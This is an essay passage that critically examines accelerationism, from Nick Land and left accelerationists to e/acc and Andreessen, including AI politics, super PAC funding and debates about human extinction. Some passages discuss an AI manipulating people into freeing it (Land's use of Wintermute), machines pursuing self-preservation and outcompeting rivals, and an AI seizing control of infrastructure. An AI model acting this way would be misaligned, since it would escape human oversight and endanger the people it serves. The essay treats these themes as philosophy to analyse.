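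Andreessen's manifesto contains evidence against it, however. He writes that intrinsic motives, such as the satisfaction of building something new, last longer than wealth or fame. He also praises Richard Nixon's Project Independence of 1973, which he describes as a call for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000. A president who sets such a target is engaged in planning. Srnicek and Williams likewise look back to the government-funded space programmes of the mid-twentieth century. Rivalry between states has evidently driven technology without consumer demand, though left accelerationists were hoping for something else to drive it.

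Srnicek has since shifted his focus from what capitalism prevents to who owns what it produces. The publisher's description of his book *Silicon Empires*, in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), presents AI as likely "to consolidate the power and position of Big Tech". In The Blockchain Socialist's podcast episode *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he discussed why new AI companies still depend on incumbents' infrastructure and why rising training costs may widen the gap between open and closed models. *AI interregnum* (2026), a review of the book, opens with an apt example, Microsoft's May 2024 announcement that it was building AI into personal computers.

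The change of emphasis was wise, because capitalism now produces more than slightly better gadgets and the 2013 complaint about stagnation has aged badly. The complaint about ownership remains strong, but it does not explain what would drive acceleration. It also makes repurposing look more difficult, because a public agency would have to take over the data centres of some of the richest companies in the world or build its own.

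### Why campaign for the inevitable?

There seems to be no reason to campaign for the process if it is going to happen anyway, and Land more or less accepts this. He imagines the public announcing, "We have to do something", and answers, "You're finally saying that now?" He argues that deciding takes time and that acceleration keeps reducing the time available, so institutions end up debating conditions that have already passed. This is a fair explanation of why regulators act late, but they can still shut down a data centre when they do act.

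Mark Fisher, a cultural theorist and former member of the CCRU, thought that Land's position could lead to "political nullity". Mackay, who reported this criticism to Jiménez de Cisneros, did not think the position was wrong merely because it disappoints "our need to feel like agents of history". But he noted that theorising seems to imply that there is something to be done. He also found an older alternative in Marx and Veblen, who thought the process was inevitable but that people might still hasten it by political means.

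Jezos and Bayeslord give the same sort of answer. They want e/acc to acknowledge the adaptive process and also to "help its acceleration". These aims are consistent, because people can change the speed of a process even if they can't change its direction. If machine intelligence were bound to spread through the galaxy, but would start in 2080 with help instead of 2100 without it, there would still be a reason to campaign for the earlier start.

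The answer works only if opponents can do no more than delay the outcome. But *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* warns that holding civilisation in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". If civilisation can fail, at least one other outcome is possible, so speed is not the only concern.

The problem for e/acc gets worse when we compare the length of a delay with the length of the future it postpones. Suppose that a good future would last a million years and that every year counts the same. A delay of twenty years would then lose 0.002 per cent of the total. A safety measure that slowed AI by two decades would be worth it if it raised the chance of reaching that future by slightly more than 0.002 percentage points. The longer the future, the weaker the case for hurrying. E/acc can reply that people alive now would lose far more than 0.002 per cent of what matters to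 them, since many would die of diseases that AI might have cured. That is Andreessen's argument, and it is a good one, but it rests on the interests of living people rather than the will of the universe.

Andreessen does not consistently believe in inevitability. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined". Elsewhere he describes the techno-capital machine as a spiral that never ends, then urges accelerationism "to ensure the fulfillment" of the Law of Accelerating Returns, which would be unnecessary if it were a law of nature. The claim that the future is open is the stronger part of his argument because it gives people a reason to act, but it gives the same reason to those who want AI to go more slowly.

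Another reason to campaign is to raise morale. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to degrowth and to pessimism about AI. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* welcomes Andreessen's manifesto as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. If engineers build less when they expect the worst, making them more optimistic would speed up development, whether or not e/acc's thermodynamic argument holds.

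### Choosing voice

The investors around e/acc have sought influence through electoral politics. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. That month they also explained on their podcast why they were backing Donald Trump for president. 404 Media reported that supporters of rapid AI development were thrilled when Trump chose as his running mate J. D. Vance, a former venture capitalist whose fund had raised money from Andreessen. Around the time of Trump's election, the writer Nadia Asparouhova told Marketplace that the e/acc label had probably already peaked and given way to wider confidence across the industry.

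In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) doubts the stated motive. He notes that Andreessen had been on the board of Meta, which is not "little tech", for years, and that he and Horowitz spent much of the podcast complaining that President Biden would not meet them. That grievance is compatible with the stated motive, and Masnick can't show which weighed more.

The 2013 manifesto describes a precedent for this alliance. Srnicek and Williams observed that Thatcher and Reagan combined deregulation with Victorian family values, and took this as typical of capitalism, which breaks up old social forms and then props up others. In 2025 Compact reported that religious conservatives, ethno-nationalists and the "tech right" were together in the White House. Land had described much the same coalition among neoreactionary bloggers a decade earlier, but it had gained power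 by the democratic means he had told people to avoid. Land, who says his ideas arrive from the future, admitted that the situation was "a shock", that he could claim no "prophetic vindication", and that Trump's return had put him in "back to the drawing board mode".

Trump also surprised the investors. By June 2026 Masnick was writing that Trump was "shutting down AI", and 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* makes the same complaint on the accelerationists' behalf. Accelerationists use "decel" to mean someone who wants to slow technology down.

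Meanwhile Andreessen had been funding a campaign against regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that he and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or fund that can spend without limit on American elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The fund's backers argue that regulation entrenches large companies and helps China, and they want one federal law to override state laws. Verdon still seems to be arguing in public that fear of AI concentrates power. His July 2026 conversation with Hsu includes a segment headed "Doomers Power Centralization" and ends with a debate about pausing AI.

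Srnicek and e/acc disagree about what keeps small companies out. If it is regulation, as e/acc holds, then deregulation should spread power more widely. Srnicek's account points instead to the price of training a model, which deregulation would not lower. The fact that OpenAI's president is among the donors doesn't settle the matter, but it makes the little-tech story harder to believe.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the fund had reported no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections. By Gage's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups favouring safety or tighter control spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went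 against the industry. These results don't prove that regulation is a good idea, but they count against the view that politics cannot affect the pace of AI development.

### Two verdicts on e/acc's politics

On the blog Xenogothic in December 2023, Colquhoun called e/acc "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal optimism about markets. Colquhoun still identifies as an accelerationist and uses the word to mean a revolutionary sentiment. Fisher had defined accelerationism's aim as accelerating the processes that capitalism "cannot but obstruct", such as desires it creates and can't satisfy. E/acc's supporters don't think capitalism obstructs these processes, so they have only regulators to revolt against.

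Garry Tan of Y Combinator cheerfully accepted part of this description. He had protested online that he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was nonpartisan, and that its supporters wanted as much "human abundance as possible". A stronger version of his answer would be that people wanted a revolution as a means to something else, usually freedom from poverty and drudgery, so they lose nothing by skipping it if growth can deliver that.

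Citation Needed objects that these philosophies always seem to suit people who are getting rich from technology. That is a reason to be suspicious of them, but it doesn't refute them. One counterargument is an estimate Andreessen cites from the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. If that holds for AI, the investors' greed hardly matters. But the estimate is an average over past technologies, many of which competitors could eventually copy, and Srnicek's point about infrastructure is a reason to expect the owners of AI to keep more.

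Noys thinks e/acc continues earlier accelerationism, while Colquhoun thinks it betrays it. In November 2025 Noys cited e/acc as proof of "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism", and he argued that even the misunderstandings of accelerationism grew from tensions it already contained. The 2013 manifesto gives him some support. Srnicek and Williams name Land alongside Marx as the model accelerationist thinker, and they propose copying the Mont Pelerin Society, the club through which Hayek and his allies spread free-market ideas. They wanted institutions, friendly media and rich benefactors, all of which Andreessen's side has acquired, though there is no sign that it was following their advice.

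Colquhoun's test would also exclude Land, who by Colquhoun's own account never hated capitalism, yet Land wrote much of what Mackay published. So Noys is right that pro-capitalist accelerationism is older than e/acc, but he is less convincing when he treats e/acc as the same politics. Land wanted to be rid of politics and was content for capitalism to destroy the society around it, whereas Tan promises abundance and Andreessen funds candidates for Congress.

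## What becomes of human beings in each account

Tan's promise of "human abundance" assumes that there will still be people to enjoy it. Land, by contrast, wrote in "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Other writers in the Mackay editions disagree with Land on this point, and e/acc's founders are closer to his view than Tan's remark suggests.

### The Human Security System

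Land was an antihumanist, meaning he refused to treat human beings, their reason or their interests as the measure of value or the makers of history. He called what he opposed the "Human Security System". In his "Meltdown", the term covers every kind of government, from the state down to a person's control over themselves. Mackay and Brassier's *Editors' Introduction* (2011) to *Fanged Noumena* also applies it to the human body.

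By their account, Land's attack on the human began as an attack on racism. Kant had argued that the mind imposes its own forms on whatever it experiences, so it can't experience anything wholly foreign. Land saw the same arrangement in apartheid South Africa, which kept black workers at a distance while forcing them into the labour market. He thought xenophobia was at the root of what counted as human, and at first he looked to militant feminism to destroy it. This makes his antihumanism easier to understand, but it doesn't justify what came later, because if the category of "human" has left most people out, the obvious remedy is to include them.

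By "Meltdown", Land had given the revolutionary role to capital. Nietzsche wrote that man is something to be overcome, and Land changed this to "Man is something for it to overcome", where "it" is capital. The essay describes AI as a slave, bound by rules like those the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to stop robots from harming people, and says it has to be cunning from the start. Land's model was Wintermute, an AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) that manipulates people into setting it free.

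Land had a general reason for siding with Wintermute. He held that organisation is suppression, because cells, bodies and societies all hold together by restraining what their parts could otherwise do. If that is right, a species has no special claim to last. Mackay and Brassier reasonably object that if everything organised is suppressed, down to the rocks, it is unclear why capitalism alone should be able to release it, since capitalism is organised too.

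"Nothing human makes it out" could mean that people die out or that they change until "human" no longer describes them. "Meltdown" supports both readings, since its characters tinker with their DNA and it describes "trashed meat all over the place". Urbanomic's page for the book quotes Land on "impending human extinction". The forecast included a list of dates at shrinking intervals that trails off after 2011. If Land's admirers say the dates were part of the fiction, they can hardly praise him as a prophet.

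In 2014, Mackay told Jiménez de Cisneros that, on this view, human beings and their politics are a "drag" on intelligence, so being "on the side of intelligence" means giving up all caution about what capital does to people and the planet. Mackay was describing the position, but he and Brassier had written more favourably of it in 2011, when they hoped the book would inspire "new assaults against the Human Security System". They also wrote that Land's hope of escaping humanity had "experimentally failed". The experiment they recommended was one in thought and writing, and they were not wishing for anyone's extinction.

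### Whether a mind can serve any goal

Many people who worry about AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Land later argued against this in a blog post, "Against Orthogonality". Pollack explains in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that Land starts from the idea that some basic drives would motivate any intelligence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs energy and has to stay switched on, and it would do better if it were more intelligent. Defenders of orthogonality regard these as means to the machine's real goal. Land thinks they are the only goals that last, because an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete one that doesn't.

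Suppose two machines start equal. One puts everything into improving itself and grows by 50 per cent a year. The other diverts a tenth of its growth to making paperclips, so it grows by 45 per cent a year. After fifty years the first machine is more than five times as large as the second and can presumably take its paperclips.

But the paperclip-maker could put everything into self-improvement until it had no rivals left, and make its paperclips afterwards. Until then, nobody could tell it apart from Land's machine. Land could answer that there will always be rivals, so it would never start making paperclips. The disagreement then depends on whether competition ever ends. If one machine can win outright, its original goal matters enormously.

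Land rejects orthogonality, but the machine in his argument, whose only goal is to become more intelligent, has no more use for people than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Some other critics of orthogonality expect a very intelligent machine to work out that it ought to be kind, and Land's argument gives them no reason to expect this.

### Negarestani's inhumanism

*#Accelerate* contains a very different answer. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani describes inhumanism as "the extended practical elaboration of humanism". He begins by distinguishing sentience (responsiveness to the world) from sapience (the ability to give and ask for reasons). A smoke alarm only responds to smoke, whereas a person who shouts "fire" makes a claim that others can question, and should withdraw it if the smoke came from a toaster.

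Negarestani thinks sapience is what matters about being human, and that it brings commitments. Someone who commits to a claim takes on whatever follows from it, including things they didn't foresee. People who declared that all men are equal, for example, later had to face what this implied about slaves and women. In the same way, a commitment to humanity obliges people to keep revising what "human" means, and the results may look nothing like their present picture of themselves. Negarestani calls this revising the inhuman. He thinks antihumanists repeat the mistake of the pious humanists they attack, because both confuse the significance of human beings with reverence for them.

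Scholars differ on how close Negarestani is to Land. Guariento (2017) considers Negarestani's upgradable human the only possible follow-up to Land's project of escaping the Human Security System. *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* finds an echo of Land in Negarestani's complaints about the left but makes clear that his essay is not antihuman.

In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, a Triple Ampersand talk that appeared on 26 December 2025, Negarestani accuses Land of treating whatever wins as right. He argues that even if self-improving machines out-competed all others, this would show who survives and would justify nothing. He also attacks Land's argument about "Pythia", an intelligence that seeks only its own increase, named after the oracle at Delphi. Land reasons that if everything we want leads through Pythia, then we really want Pythia. Negarestani replies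 that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen.

Land calls the process an improvement, if an obscure one, which weakens any claim that he isn't trying to justify anything. Negarestani points out that nobody can defend something as an improvement if the improvement is obscure in principle. He has less patience with Land's methods, and recalls a Warwick event in 1996 at which Land hid behind the stage and croaked invocations over a soundtrack instead of reading a paper. In Negarestani's view, this replaced argument with an initiation rite.

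Negarestani's alternative is more generous to machines than most humanism is. He regards being human as "a transferable right", which anything able to make judgments and answer for them could acquire. People would then be wrong to use such a machine as a tool. He would refuse authority to a machine that nobody can question or correct, however capable it is, and he denies that it would be intelligent. But a machine can fail his test and still take control of a power grid. He has a strong argument that this wouldn't be right, but the argument doesn't make it less likely.

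### Mackay on artificial general intelligence

Mackay ended the 2014 interview by asking which intelligence accelerationists hope to bring about: the blind growth of capital, the collective reasoning that Negarestani describes, or something nobody could ever control for political purposes. He did not choose, but added that "intelligence is not necessarily 'our' friend".

Four years later Mackay introduced Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* at its launch in New York. In their published conversation, he counts "proliferating doomsday/singularity scenarios" among the things people have to scream about, along with dependence on technology and the waste of "what little human intelligence is left". He admires Negarestani for refusing to be hysterical about them. The book examines what a community of simple robots would need to become intelligent, starting with a shared language, and so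 turns a vague dread into engineering problems. Mackay finds in it "a minimal but robust form of philosophical optimism", though as the book's editor he could be expected to speak warmly of it.

In Mackay's summary, Negarestani thinks intelligence must keep expanding and ceases to exist if it is "trapped in a box", whether the box is a human frame or a gadget. People therefore have a responsibility to keep remaking themselves. Mackay says this could mean letting intelligence grow out of us, or making ourselves into an artificial general intelligence.

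Negarestani then asks why an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans. He means that AI researchers should stop taking human tastes as their standard, but the question is also awkward for anyone who expects to own an AGI that serves them.

### Two promises from e/acc

Jezos and Bayeslord write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence. They contrast this with transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and say that some in e/acc, including Jezos, are "post-humanists". They argue that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into something other than living tissue to reach the stars, where most free energy lies. They expect people will one day see an exclusive concern with the human form as they now see the belief that the sun goes round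 the earth.

They also argue that humans would never have evolved if every earlier species had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself". That is true, but the earlier species did not benefit, so our extinct ancestors would have had no obvious reason to favor our evolution.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two views that the e/acc founders blur. Some people regard AI as humanity's rightful heir even if humans die out, while others want posthumans who are transformed versions of people alive today. The *Notes* say that consciousness will be "transduced", which suggests that the same consciousness carries over into a new form, as a microphone turns sound into current. A fork, by contrast, is a new line of descent.

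Andreessen, by contrast, writes that the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", because it serves us. His claim has some support, since companies in a market make money by giving customers what they want. But customers need money, and if machines become better than people at every job, most people's spending will depend on what they own and on whether the law still protects it. Andreessen's promise therefore depends on property law, courts and police, which all belong to what Land called the Human Security System and wanted to get rid of.

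His promise is also hard to reconcile with the founders' belief, based on physics, that resources go to whatever captures them best. If that is true, a machine that devotes effort to people who can't pay is at a disadvantage.

### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves as if it were conscious but experiences nothing. The e/acc founders want to preserve consciousness, so a galaxy full of zombies would be a bad outcome for them. They tell readers not to worry, because zombies "will be at a thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds.

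The argument requires that selection favours whatever is better at capturing resources, and that being conscious makes a mind better at this. The founders defend the first premise at length but offer almost nothing for the second. They only posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, in a "simple phase transition".

This doesn't supply the missing premise. If enough intelligence always brings consciousness, then highly intelligent zombies can't exist, and so can't lose out to conscious beings. If they can exist, someone has to show that experience itself is useful. It might be a by-product, like the redness of blood, which comes from the molecule that carries oxygen. Carrying oxygen keeps us alive, but the colour does nothing for the circulation. If consciousness also used up energy, selection would favour the zombies.

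Defenders of e/acc can appeal to evolution to argue that capable machines might be conscious. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so natural selection would tend to remove anything in it that served no purpose, yet people are conscious. Perhaps consciousness allows separate parts of a mind to share information and plan together, in which case a machine that did this well might need it too. This argument is reasonable for animals but weaker for machines, because evolution could only modify existing brains. Engineers can start again with a different design, as they did with aeroplanes, which fly faster than birds without flapping their wings.

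Even if defenders were right about the long run, zombies could do a lot of damage first. An unconscious AI would only have to beat human beings, and could then stop anyone from building a conscious rival. Conscious minds could also win and be miserable, and then Negarestani's objection to Land would apply to the founders too.

### The same forecast, with and without regret

Land largely agrees with the predictions of people who fear that AI will end the human species, but he does not object to that outcome. In 2017 he described a process in which mankind is the "temporary host, not its master." People who fear this outcome hope to give AI a goal that is safe for humans, but Land thinks no such goal would survive competition.

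E/acc's supporters can dispute the forecast that machines will replace us, as Andreessen does, or accept it and count the new minds as a gain, as the *Notes* allow. The second reply doesn't strengthen the first, because someone who hopes machines will work for us won't be reassured that the minds replacing us will enjoy their lives.

The founders' own values also give them a reason for caution. If what matters is the spread of consciousness, handing the future to machines that turn out not to be conscious would lose what matters. Even a posthumanist who would gladly make way for conscious machines should want to know beforehand whether they are conscious. Finding out may require the kind of delay that e/acc opposes.

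### Whether techno-optimists have misread Land

In Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê argues that Silicon Valley's techno-optimists and white-supremacist terrorists have both misunderstood accelerationism, which began as "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". On Lê's reading, Land's changes of politics all served one aim, to attack our habit of treating reality as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, by producing an intelligence far greater than ours.

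One can accept this attack on human self-importance without wanting the species to end. In an earlier journal article, Lê describes how Brassier, Mackay's co-editor, kept Land's use of death against anthropocentrism but tied it to the eventual destruction of the solar system, which no politics can prevent and nobody needs to hasten. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) also takes Land's arguments seriously and looks for a moral outlook that "doesn't abandon our own agency".

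Lê is right about Andreessen, and the mistake is old. Mackay and Brassier noted in 2011 that people in the 1990s had wrongly associated Land with the Californian optimism of *Wired* magazine.

But the charge fits e/acc's founders much less well. Lê writes in Aeon that effective accelerationists think techno-capitalism "only improves our lives", and his evidence is Andreessen's manifesto. Jezos and Bayeslord had already written that intelligence should leave the human body behind. They are far more cheerful about this than Land, and they want consciousness to survive it, but they can't be accused of overlooking that humans might not be part of the future. They also derived their view from physics, so it isn't clear that they were interpreting Land.

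*Fanged Noumena* also shows that the contrast between a dark Land and an optimistic Silicon Valley is too simple. In a late piece that Mackay and Brassier quote with some dismay, Land writes, "Whatever you want, capitalism is the most reliable way to get it", a claim that would fit unchanged in Andreessen's manifesto.
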